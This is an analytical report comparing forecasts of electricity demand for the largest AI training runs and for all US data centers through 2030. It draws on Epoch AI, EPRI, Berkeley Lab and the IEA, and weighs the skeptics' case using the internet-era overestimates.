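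By the study's estimate, a 5 GW campus could still finish the on-trend training run if it trained for more than 300 days. OpenAI's planned 8 GW campus is above the study's range, but it will not be complete by 2030.

### The 2025 forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

For the 2025 paper, the researchers replaced the single worked example with a range for each growth rate.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
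|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) | Trend among the largest models since 2018 |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33 to 1.52 times | Chip trends of 26% and 40%, with and without a switch to 8-bit numbers |
| Training duration | 1.10 to 1.20 times | A judgment that faster growth cannot last |
| Resulting power | 2.6 times (2.2 to 2.9) | Compute divided by the other two |

They repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6-fold growth a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold.

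A trendline through the largest known training runs reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth from there gives 4 GW at the lowest growth rate, 9 to 10 GW at the median, and 16 GW at the highest. These figures are peak facility power. A cluster in this range running at full power all year would use the equivalent of 0.8% to 3.2% of average US generation in 2025.

The 6 GW estimate from 2024 implied nearly the same growth, 2.4 times a year over six years. The newer forecast is higher mainly because it starts from a larger cluster. EPRI puts the cluster behind Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at around 150 MW, compared with 27 MW for Llama 3.1 the year before. Starting from Grok 3 instead of the trendline would nearly double the forecast, to between 8 and 31 GW.

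Another way to forecast is to extrapolate from data on the clusters themselves. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year. On that trend, the largest would need 9 GW in June 2030. PYMNTS reported the projected cost of this system, $200 billion. The paper's agreement with the other forecasts supports them only modestly, because three of the paper's four authors worked at Epoch AI and the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

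### Whether compute will keep growing fourfold

The estimate depends most on the growth of training compute, which EPRI calls a key uncertainty. The case for continued growth is that the trend has lasted through several changes that might have ended it. Compute kept growing when language models replaced image-recognition models at the frontier around 2020. Each year, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level, and developers have used the freed compute to train more capable models.

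In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted attention with models that used around 10% as much training compute as comparable American ones. One of them needed only about 3 MW. All the large US cloud companies still announced substantial increases in AI investment for 2025.

Reasoning models are a more serious challenge to the trend. They improve by doing more computation while answering a question, so developers could spend money on that instead of on larger training runs. According to the paper, however, these models also need training, which works better at larger scale, and a better-trained model needs less computation per answer. This seems a good reason to expect training to keep growing, though not necessarily at a fourfold rate.

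Cost is the main argument against extrapolating the trend. The paper predicts that growth will slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", because the price of the hardware and its power needs were both roughly doubling every year. It does not forecast when AI revenue would stop justifying the expense.

### When runs stop getting longer

For a given amount of compute, a run that lasts twice as long needs half the power. Training runs grew longer by 26% a year among notable models from 2010, and by about 50% a year among the largest models from 2018. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days, and another six years of 26% growth would bring that to 400 days.

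Beyond some length, a training run produces a worse model than a shorter run that starts later and finishes on the same day, because the later run can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's earlier work put this limit at 14 to 15 months, and its later estimate is about 9 months. Epoch AI expects training runs for the largest language models to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

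If the duration of training runs grows more slowly while compute keeps growing at the same rate, developers have to run more chips at the same time, which takes more power. If duration grows by 15% a year instead of 26%, the final run after five years needs 58% more power. With no growth in duration, it would need twice as much power as with 15% growth.

Developers could instead accept slower growth in compute. Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, so the whole trend could slow without it. For this reason, the 2025 paper also includes a simpler forecast that extends the past growth in power of 2.2 times a year without splitting it into causes. That gives about 4 GW in 2030. The higher figures depend on developers building clusters faster than they have before to make up for the lost training time.

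### What the researchers did not model

The largest omission is electricity supply. EPRI did not model how many gigawatts developers could get, and considers it unclear whether a 10 GW training run is feasible by 2030, even if spread across several sites.

The forecast also holds some kinds of efficiency constant. A server draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, and cooling and other building loads add 10% to 30%. Training typically achieves 30% to 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Better engineering could raise that share and reduce the number of chips a run needs, but the researchers found no clear trend to extrapolate.

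The growth rates also affect each other, which weakens the extrapolation. A breakthrough in chip efficiency could lead developers to train larger models with the same power, as Aschenbrenner expects. The paper responds that compute growth has been stable through many changes in the industry. A larger run also needs more data and preliminary experiments, so developers can't immediately use every gain in efficiency.

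### More than 50 gigawatts for all US AI

The estimate of more than 50 GW for all US AI by 2030 comes from the same paper. It assumes that the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity, which was about 10 GW in 2025.

| Method | Growth per year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in installed Nvidia chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 70 GW |
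| Large cloud companies' investment keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 40% | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of that investment | 5% | 30 GW |

Three of the four methods give 50 GW or more. The lowest estimate is six times the 2025 level, because even flat spending adds about 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide every year. EPRI does not consider any of these projections robust evidence about the end of the decade, since the higher ones require investment to keep growing very quickly.

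### How the inputs look in 2026

Measured compute growth is now faster than either study assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Little public data supports the recent part of that trend. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, a 2025 model that used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers often don't disclose enough to estimate the compute of newer runs.

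GPT-5 also fell short of the trend in its own series. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release had been about 100 times larger than the previous version, and continuing the pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5 in 2025. Grok 4 was nonetheless ahead of the 2024 study's schedule. Growing from Grok 4's training compute to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030 takes an increase of only 3.3 times a year.

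Costs and chip supply make growth of 5 times a year harder to sustain. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year, compared with the 2.4 times that the 2025 paper cited. At 3.5 times a year, costs would grow more than 500-fold in five years. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5 times a year. If efficiency improves 40% a year, the electricity those chips use grows about 1.8 times a year. A training run whose electricity use grows 2.6 times a year would therefore need a growing share of the new chips.

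The efficiency assumptions have held up better. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year. The figures for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also fit the range. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about 17-fold, so computing power per watt rose about 33% a year. This is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI estimated the computing power partly from the gigawatt figures. The assumption of 1,700 watts per H100 also looks right. Epoch AI now multiplies the rated power of AI chips by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data center, which would give 1,750 watts.

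Training runs have recently been getting about 40% longer each year, a faster increase than the 2025 paper projected. With compute growing 5 times a year and efficiency also improving by 40% a year, power grows by a factor of 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or 2.55, each year. This is close to the paper's median because longer runs offset the faster growth in compute. At this rate, power would rise from 80 MW at the start of 2025 to about 9 GW at the start of 2030. If runs stop getting longer in May 2027 and compute growth does not slow, power would instead reach about 21 GW, above the paper's range.

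The 2024 study's assumption that a company could devote 80% of its computing power to training when it started its largest run looks like its most doubtful one in 2026. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments instead of final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs got less than a quarter of the total.

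A yearly average can understate the peak, since a company may give most of its chips to one run for three months and to experiments for the other nine. The split also doesn't change the forecasts of 6 GW and 4 to 16 GW, only how large a company has to be to attempt such a run. A 6 GW run requires 7.5 GW of total capacity if 80% is available for it, and 24 GW if only 25% is. OpenAI could reach 24 GW by the start of 2030 if its fleet grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, well below the tripling it achieved in both 2024 and 2025.

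### What would have to change to reach 100 gigawatts

Changing one input at a time shows how far the 2025 forecast is from 100 GW. The calculation below starts from 80 MW at the beginning of 2025 and uses central values for the paper's inputs, with compute growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, efficiency by 1.42 and duration by 1.15.

| Change to the central forecast | Growth in power per year | Power at the start of 2030 |
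|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 times | 9 GW |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.0 times | 18 GW |
| Compute grows 5 times a year | 3.1 times | 22 GW |
| Chips stop getting more efficient | 3.7 times | 52 GW |
| Neither duration nor efficiency improves | 4.2 times | 105 GW |
| Compute grows 6.8 times a year | 4.2 times | 100 GW |

Efficiency is the most important input and has the longest record. EPRI notes that computers have become 30% to 55% more energy-efficient each year since 1950, and that theoretical limits should not stop the improvement for at least another decade. A training run would reach 100 GW by the start of 2030 only if efficiency stopped improving and runs stopped getting longer, or if compute grew much faster than even the 2026 estimate.

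Extending the extrapolation by one year, to the end of 2030, raises the estimate to 23 GW at the central rate, or to 66 GW with compute growing fivefold a year. If the central rate somehow continued, the largest run would pass 100 GW in mid-2032. At the historical rate of 2.2 times a year, it would pass 100 GW at the start of 2034.

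## What Berkeley Lab and EPRI project for all US data centers

Besides training AI models, US data centers are used for running AI models for users and for hosting websites, payrolls and video streaming. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, projects that all US data centers together will use 521 to 843 TWh of electricity in 2030, with a central estimate of 649 TWh. EPRI projects roughly 380 to 790 TWh. A single cluster drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 TWh, more than the top of either range.

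Berkeley Lab counts the computers that companies are buying, while EPRI counts the buildings they are putting up.

### Data-center electricity use up to 2024

Data centers' electricity use rose between 2000 and 2010, as companies built them for the early internet, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024). Electricity use then stayed nearly flat until 2017, even though data centers did far more computing, because servers became more efficient and companies moved work from small, wasteful server rooms to large cloud data centers. Worldwide, data traffic grew by 600% and data-center workloads by 340% between 2015 and 2022, but data centers' electricity use grew by only 20% to 70%, according to EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024).

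US use has risen quickly since then. Estimates from EPRI, Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group broadly agree that it rose from 60–80 TWh around 2017 to 150–200 TWh in 2023. The latest Berkeley Lab study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption.

Even the past figures are estimates, because nobody meters the country's data centers as a group. Berkeley Lab's previous report, from December 2024, put 2023 use at 176 TWh. The new growth rates imply about 168 TWh, which is lower mainly because market researchers have since reduced their count of AI chips shipped. EPRI compared its state estimates with electricity sales. Its estimated increase of 15 TWh in Virginia between 2020 and 2023 closely matched the growth in commercial sales, but the increase it expected in Arizona was hard to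 find in the sales data, perhaps because other customers were using less.

Neither group bases its forecast on how many questions people will ask chatbots, and recent experience suggests this is wise. In May 2024, EPRI quoted an estimate that putting a language model behind every Google search would take 29 TWh a year. Two years later, the International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated that simple AI answers to all conventional internet searches would take less than 4 TWh. Meanwhile, people had started using AI to make videos and carry out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

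### Berkeley Lab counts the servers

Smith and colleagues start with sales data and forecasts from the market-research firms IDC and Omdia. Just over 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024, and IDC expects 19 million to ship in 2030. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from companies such as Nvidia, and the rest are custom chips (ASICs) that Google, Amazon, Meta and others design for their own use.

The lab then estimates how many servers are running by adding each year's shipments and removing servers that have reached the end of their life, which it assumes is five years for those with AI chips. The number of AI servers rises from about 4 million in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030, when there are also almost 30 million conventional servers.

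Servers rarely draw their maximum power, so the next step is an average:

average power = (working power × share of time working) + (idle power × share of time idle)

In the lab's central estimate, which it calls the reference case, a server that answers users' requests is busy 20% of the time in 2030 and otherwise idles at 20% of its maximum power. A hypothetical AI server with a maximum of 10 kilowatts that draws 7 kilowatts when busy would average 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2, or 3 kilowatts, more than half of it idle power. Utilization is low because companies install enough servers for the busiest hour of the day. The lab assumes that training servers are busy 80% of the time but account for only about 20% of the power of AI servers in 2030, down from 35% in 2024.

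Berkeley Lab calculates the servers' annual energy use by multiplying their number by their average power and by 8,760 hours. It adds storage and networking equipment, then multiplies by the ratio of facility power to IT power. This ratio is about 1.14 at AI sites. Across all data centers, it falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030 as more computing moves to efficient buildings.

In this calculation, AI servers use 55% of all data-center electricity in 2030, an average of 41 GW, or about 46 GW with cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI and EPRI's estimate of more than 50 GW for US AI is for capacity, and a fleet that draws an average of 46 GW would need considerably more than 46 GW of capacity.

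In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data-center electricity use grows by 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, by 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh, and by 21% a year after that. EIA's figures for commercial sales, which include data centers, provide a rough check. Those sales rose by 42 TWh in 2025, the same as Berkeley Lab's estimated increase for data centers alone, which would mean that use in the rest of the sector didn't grow. For 2026, the lab projects another 68 TWh for data centers, while EIA expects total commercial use to grow by only about 55 TWh.

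The gap does not prove the lab wrong, because data centers that make their own power do not appear in electricity sales, and shops and offices may be using less. Part of the gap could also come from the lab's published formulas, which count a server shipped in December as running for the whole year. That would put the estimate about half a year ahead of actual use.

### How far each assumption moves the 2030 figure

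Berkeley Lab tested four of its assumptions one at a time, then combined the lowest and the highest values. The average power draws are calculated from its energy figures.

| Case | What changes | Energy in 2030 (TWh) | Average draw (GW) | Share of US electricity, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | Nothing | 649 | 74 | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 66 | 10.5% |
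| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | 67 | 10.7% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 | 76 | 12.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Servers answering requests work more and idle at higher power | 782 | 89 | 14.2% |
| All low values | | 521 | 59 | 9.5% |
| All high values | | 843 | 96 | 15.3% |

The number of chips is uncertain because manufacturers have firm orders for only six months to two years ahead. The reference case may also count too many custom chips in the United States. IDC uses the same total for the country as for the world, although Google, for example, rents out its chips in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The lab found no data on how many are abroad. However, Omdia forecasts many more custom chips than IDC, possibly because it includes some unrelated to AI.

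The evidence on lifetimes is contradictory, even within Google. An unnamed Google architect expected data-center GPUs to last one to three years, while Google has said its eight-year-old AI chips are still fully in use. Cutting the average life to four years lowers the projected number of AI servers in 2030 to 16 million, but total electricity use falls by only 9%, partly because conventional servers and storage keep running as before.

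Idle power matters most, and Berkeley Lab has little data on it. An AI server measured at Brookhaven National Laboratory drew 20% of its maximum power when idle, and a hardware architect at a large chip company agreed with that figure. Other industry experts told Berkeley Lab that idle power could reach 50% in commercial data centers, because operators keep servers ready so that users don't have to wait. The High Inference Energy case assumes 30% idle power, and also that these servers work 30% of the time. The hypothetical 10-kilowatt server would then average 4.2 kilowatts instead of 3. If the 50% estimate is right, total use would probably exceed the top of Berkeley Lab's range.

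Smith and colleagues describe the combined range of 521 to 843 TWh as a stress test, because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The range covers uncertainty about the equipment and how its owners run it. The lab did not try to model a fall in AI investment, a technical breakthrough or a shortage of grid power, and it counts servers as running even if their site has no electricity.

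### Berkeley Lab's December 2024 forecast

The lab's previous report projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity. The new reference case is 464 TWh for that year, close to the middle of the old range.

The forecast looks stable because large revisions in opposite directions offset each other. IDC cut its forecast of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger chips that cost more and draw more power. Berkeley Lab added custom chips, which the 2024 report had left out. It also lowered the share of time it assumes servers spend answering requests, from 40% to a level that reaches only 20% in 2030. The lower assumption came from industry experts, and the lab still has no measurements to confirm it. The forecast could therefore shift substantially in the next update if only one of these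 inputs changes.

### EPRI counts the building projects

EPRI's February 2026 forecast starts from data on the data centers in each state that are operating, under construction or planned. Its three scenarios differ in how many of the unfinished sites are running by 2030.

| Scenario | Sites under construction | Sites in advanced planning | Sites in early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
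|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI's scenarios range from roughly 380 to 790 TWh, or an average draw of 43 to 90 GW. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026), a presentation by an EPRI vice president, gives slightly higher figures of 45 and 94 GW. Even the low scenario is about double the 177 to 192 TWh that EPRI estimates for 2024.

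EPRI's totals include cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out. EPRI estimated that AI used 15% to 25% of data-center electricity at the start of its forecast.

Data centers use a larger share of electricity in some states than they do nationally. They already use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects that share to reach roughly 40% to 60% by 2030, mostly because of projects already under construction or in advanced planning. In the medium scenario, the share also passes 20% in Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), a summary of the 2026 study, also describes growth in states with little capacity today, such as Ohio and Louisiana, and attributes it to developers looking for land and access to power, especially for large AI training centers.

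### Why EPRI's range rose by about 60%

EPRI published two forecasts in 2024, and the size of the increase depends on which one you compare with the new range. The May 2024 forecast started from 152 TWh in 2023 and applied growth rates of 3.7% to 15% a year, which gave 196 to 404 TWh in 2030, or 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity. The lowest rate came from a pre-ChatGPT projection of the industry's finances. The new range is almost twice as high as the May 2024 range.

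In October 2024, EPRI raised the growth rates to between 6% and 18% a year and the 2030 share to between 5% and 11%. At those rates, data centers would go from about 4% of US demand in 2023 to using roughly 240 to 500 TWh in 2030. The 2026 range is about 60% higher, which matches the increase that *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) reports over "prior EPRI scenarios".

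EPRI attributes the increase to a surge in projects over the previous 18 months. Construction did speed up. The efficiency research group ACEEE reports that installed US data center capacity grew by 13.1 GW, or 42%, from August 2024 through July 2025.

The change of method may also have contributed. Both 2024 forecasts applied growth rates to an estimate of current use, while the 2026 forecast adds up actual projects. EPRI has not published what the old method would give with 2026 data, so it is hard to say how much of the 60% comes from new construction and how much from the new method.

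Planned data centers also vary in how likely they are to be built. In October 2024, EPRI declined to use developers' applications for grid power because many companies apply to several utilities for a single data center. The 2026 study sorts sites by stage, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In October 2026, EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* still warned that requested capacity alone is not a reliable guide to future demand. When the 2026 study came out, Thomas Wilson, one of its authors, said he saw "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed" (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

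Wilson was more confident that even a much more efficient server would have little effect on power demand by 2028. Companies order equipment years ahead, so such a server would have to reach mass production very quickly to make much difference by then.

### How much the agreement is worth

Berkeley Lab's central estimate falls within EPRI's range, and the two ranges mostly overlap. Because the two groups used different data, this agreement is better evidence than if both had based their forecasts on the same chip shipments. For example, a developer who announces the same campus in three states can inflate EPRI's count without affecting Berkeley Lab's estimate, which would instead be too high if it overestimated how many custom chips are in the United States.

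However, the same companies order the chips and plan the buildings, and they do both because they expect demand for AI to keep growing. Both forecasts are too high if that expectation is wrong or if the grid cannot supply the sites in time. EPRI modeled which power plants could meet the new demand most cheaply and found that gas plants would supply most of it under current policies. In the high scenario, companies would have to build gas plants at more than twice the recent average rate. Blanford and colleagues note that equipment shortages and permits could delay construction, but EPRI did not lower its demand figures to account for such delays.

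The forecasts are therefore best read as estimates of how much electricity data centers will want by 2030 if the current boom continues.

### The denominator problem

Berkeley Lab's 11.8% depends on a forecast of total US electricity use from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid. The forecast is about 5,500 TWh in 2030, up from about 4,085 TWh in 2024, which is growth of about 5% a year.

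Smith and colleagues point out that if NERC's total includes the same 649 TWh for data centers, all other use has to rise by 926 TWh, or 24%, in six years. That is 3.6% a year for homes, shops and factories, while total US demand grew by 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024.

NERC's total more likely includes much larger data-center forecasts than Berkeley Lab's. If all other use grew by 1% a year, data centers would account for more than 1,300 TWh of the total, twice the lab's central estimate. The share the lab calculates would then be too small, because it divides the lab's own moderate forecast by a total that includes a much higher one.

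The total of 5,500 TWh in 2030 already looks too high. EIA expects the country to use about 4,360 TWh in 2027. Reaching 5,500 TWh by 2030 would take growth of about 8% a year, which is between the growth rates of the 1950s and the 1960s.

EPRI expects total demand to grow by 2% a year in its low data-center scenario and 3.6% in its high one. The table applies those rates to Berkeley Lab's 2024 total and keeps the lab's 649 TWh.

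| Growth in total US demand | Total in 2030 (TWh) | Share of 649 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year (NERC) | 5,500 | 11.8% |
| 3.6% a year (EPRI high) | 5,050 | 12.8% |
| 3% a year | 4,880 | 13.3% |
| 2% a year (EPRI low) | 4,600 | 14.1% |

The 3% row is the most consistent because 649 TWh and 3% growth both lie about two-thirds of the way from EPRI's low scenario to its high one. In that row, Berkeley Lab's central estimate is 13.3% of US electricity, close to EPRI's medium scenario. Matching each end of the lab's range to a growth rate in the same way changes the range from 9.5–15.3% to roughly 11–16.5%.

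The effect on data centers' share of new demand is larger. They account for 33% of the country's growth from 2024 to 2030 with NERC's total, but about 58% with 3% growth, even though the forecast for data centers themselves is the same. This difference matters for deciding who should pay for new power plants. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, cites an estimate of more than 40% for the next five years.

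Percentages from different years are just as hard to compare, a problem that terawatt-hours avoid. For its May 2024 shares, EPRI assumed that all other electricity use would grow by 1% a year. Its high figure of 404 TWh was 9.1% of US electricity on that basis, but would be 7.3% of the total in Berkeley Lab's calculation.

### From 649 TWh to 148 GW

Using 649 TWh in a year means drawing 74 GW on average. Berkeley Lab estimates that those data centers would need 148 GW of interconnection capacity, because it assumes that data centers use half of their capacity on average. On the same assumption, data centers needed about 44 GW in 2024, so the grid would have to connect another 17.4 GW every year.

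Both the margin that developers ask for and spare equipment for breakdowns and maintenance keep this share low. The 50% figure is uncertain, and Smith and colleagues say the actual level "is not well documented". Some operators are trying to raise the share with better power systems and by managing when they use electricity. At 70%, the same 649 TWh would need only 106 GW of connections.

The High Inference Energy case uses 133 TWh more than the reference case with the same interconnection capacity. The buildings and servers are the same but are used more heavily, so average use of the interconnection capacity rises from 50% to 60%. A forecast in gigawatts of capacity would be the same for both cases, even though the extra energy is equivalent to a constant load of 15 GW.

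Treating 148 GW as a constant draw would overstate annual electricity use, giving almost 1,300 TWh, or about 30% of all US generation in 2025. Meeting the demand would take more than 74 GW of power plants, because the grid also has to cover peaks and plant failures. Berkeley Lab did not estimate the generating capacity required.

EPRI reports another kind of capacity, the nominal IT power of the country's data centers. Blanford and colleagues expect this to grow from 35–44 GW in 2024 to 56–132 GW in 2030. Actual demand is lower than nominal capacity. For example, data centers in the Virginia territory of the utility Dominion had a nominal capacity of about 5 GW in 2023, but their combined metered peak was 3.1 GW.

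EPRI's capacity and energy figures imply that companies will use their data centers more fully in 2030 than they did in 2024, which is a weak point in the forecast. Average draw was between 46% and 63% of nominal IT capacity in 2024, and in 2030 it is 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one. The share could rise as sites that were new in 2024 fill up with equipment, but in the high scenario many other sites would be new in 2030 and still filling up. If average draw stayed at about 55% of nominal capacity, the same data centers would use roughly 270 to 640 TWh in 2030 instead of 380 to 790.

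### The International Energy Agency's lower forecast

In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected a much smaller increase in US data-center electricity use, about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* gives the resulting 2030 total as 425 TWh.

The table puts the forecasts in the same units. To avoid the denominator problem, the last column compares each forecast with actual US generation in 2025 instead of forecast generation in 2030.

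| Forecast for 2030 | Energy (TWh) | Average draw (GW) | Compared with US generation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI low | 380 | 43 | 8.6% |
| IEA (2025) | 425 | 49 | 9.6% |
| Berkeley Lab low | 521 | 59 | 11.8% |
| Berkeley Lab reference case | 649 | 74 | 14.7% |
| EPRI high | 790 | 90 | 17.8% |
| Berkeley Lab high | 843 | 96 | 19.0% |

The IEA's figure is below Berkeley Lab's entire range, although both organizations build their estimates up from equipment in much the same way. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy. They had newer data than the IEA, including shipments for the first three quarters of 2025, but that may not fully explain the gap.

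But the IEA's 2026 update only raised its forecast for worldwide data-center electricity use in 2030 from 945 to 950 TWh, according to the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*. Use had grown by 17% in 2025, as the IEA had expected. The agency saw more investment and planned projects than a year earlier, but also tighter supplies of chips, power equipment and grid connections. It concluded that these bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely before 2030, and that use could exceed its forecast after that.

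The IEA's revised worldwide projection is hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's projection for the United States. The IEA expects data centers to increase their annual electricity use by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, the United States alone adds about 415 TWh. That would leave about 50 TWh for the rest of the world, but the IEA projected in its 2025 forecast that China would add around 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030.

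At least one of the two forecasts must therefore be far off. The IEA cites a shortage of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips as a reason to expect slower growth in the next year or two. It expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. The shortage developed around the time Berkeley Lab's shipment data end, so the lab's forecast may not fully account for it.

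## The case that demand forecasts are too high

Both Berkeley Lab and EPRI expect US data centers to use at least twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. Skeptics think forecasts like these assume the boom will last too long, underestimate gains in computer efficiency, and include data centers that will never be built. They can point to similar predictions about the internet in 1999, which were wrong by a wide margin.

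### The internet and the coal plants

In May 1999 *Forbes* ran "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that computers of all kinds used 13%. They thought half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed.

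Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, writing to *Forbes* with an industry group and the Environmental Protection Agency, put a PC and monitor at 150 watts. In offices, a PC, monitor and printer averaged about 60 watts around the clock, or 526 kilowatt-hours a year. Huber and Mills also counted twice as many business PCs as existed, and together the two errors made their total for office machines about four times too high.

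Jonathan Koomey and others at Berkeley Lab then reworked Mills's full calculation with measured data. Their memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), lowered his estimate of the internet's share of US electricity by a factor of eight, to roughly 1%. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3%, including the power used to manufacture it. National electricity sales did not fit Mills's account either, since their growth slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% as the internet spread. The 8% figure circulated anyway. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* describes a search for its origin that always led back to Huber and Mills.

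Koomey has since applied the same test to AI. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), which Nvidia funded, found no sign of explosive growth in national electricity use up to 2023, though use was growing quickly in some states. It reported that both total and commercial use fell in 2023. EIA's current figures show commercial sales rising that year, probably because the agency revised its data. Total sales rose by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025.

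The precedent is weaker evidence against today's forecasts than it first appears. Huber and Mills overestimated how much electricity computers were already using, which could be checked by measurement. Today, measured use is growing rapidly. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, reports, citing company disclosures, that Meta's data centers used 6.97 TWh in 2020 and 18.06 TWh in 2024, an increase of 27% a year.

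### Why data-center use stopped growing

The skeptics have a better precedent in the years after the internet boom, when growth in data-center electricity use slowed. In the 2016 edition of Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues estimated that US data-center electricity use rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010, and by only 4% from 2010 to 2014.

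Growth in server shipments fell from 15% a year before 2005 to 3% a year after 2010, partly because virtualization software let one machine do the work of several. Work also moved from company server rooms to very large cloud data centers, where servers were busier and cooling took less energy. Servers also drew less power when idle than before, and each disk held more data.

The 2016 report estimates that data centers would have used over 600 TWh more across the decade if servers had stayed as idle, and disks, network ports and cooling as wasteful, as they were in 2010. In that calculation, chips still get faster at their usual pace, so the saving is in addition to ordinary progress in computing.

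Computing in data centers worldwide rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018 while their energy use stayed almost flat, according to a study in *Science* described in Google's *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* (Hölzle, 2020). Eric Masanet, who led the study, said in Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) that there was enough efficiency potential for "several more years", but warned of a possible sharp rise in energy use later in the decade.

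The rise had already begun. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that use had reached 76 TWh by 2018, above the 73 TWh that the 2016 report projected for 2020. It also lowered the estimate of annual use from 2014 through 2016 to about 60 TWh, so the 2016 report had missed more growth than those two totals suggest. By 2023 use was 176 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to servers with AI chips, which the earlier trends did not cover.

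### Whether AI chips can repeat it

Some of the old savings are no longer available. Most AI servers are already in large, efficient buildings, where cooling and electrical losses add only about 14% to the power the equipment uses. Eliminating that overhead would cut total power use by 12%.

Reducing servers' idle time could save more energy. By Berkeley Lab's method, a hypothetical 10-kilowatt server that answers requests 20% of the time averages 3 kilowatts. If it were busy 40% of the time, it would average 4 kilowatts and do twice the work, so each task would take a third less energy. Removing all the building losses as well would bring the total saving to about 41%.

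AI computing is growing much faster than chip efficiency. Demand for computing rose 550% between 2010 and 2018, or 26% a year. According to Koomey and colleagues, the energy efficiency of computers at peak output has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, or 31% a year, so better chips alone could roughly keep up with demand in the 2010s. But Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even with chips getting 40% more efficient each year, the power they need grows about 2.4-fold a year. A one-time saving of 41% would offset less than a year of that growth.

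Koomey and colleagues see much more room for improvement in software and specialized hardware. They cite an example in which such changes made matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, 60,000 times faster. But AI chips are already specialized for this operation, so developers have probably achieved much of that gain.

Better algorithms give the skeptics a stronger argument. Each year they have cut the computing needed for a given AI result to about a third of what it was the year before. Combined with a 40% annual improvement in chips, that is a 4.2-fold improvement a year, faster than the growth in computing capacity. If people wanted only the AI they had last year, electricity use would fall steeply. It has risen because developers put the gains into larger models and more use.

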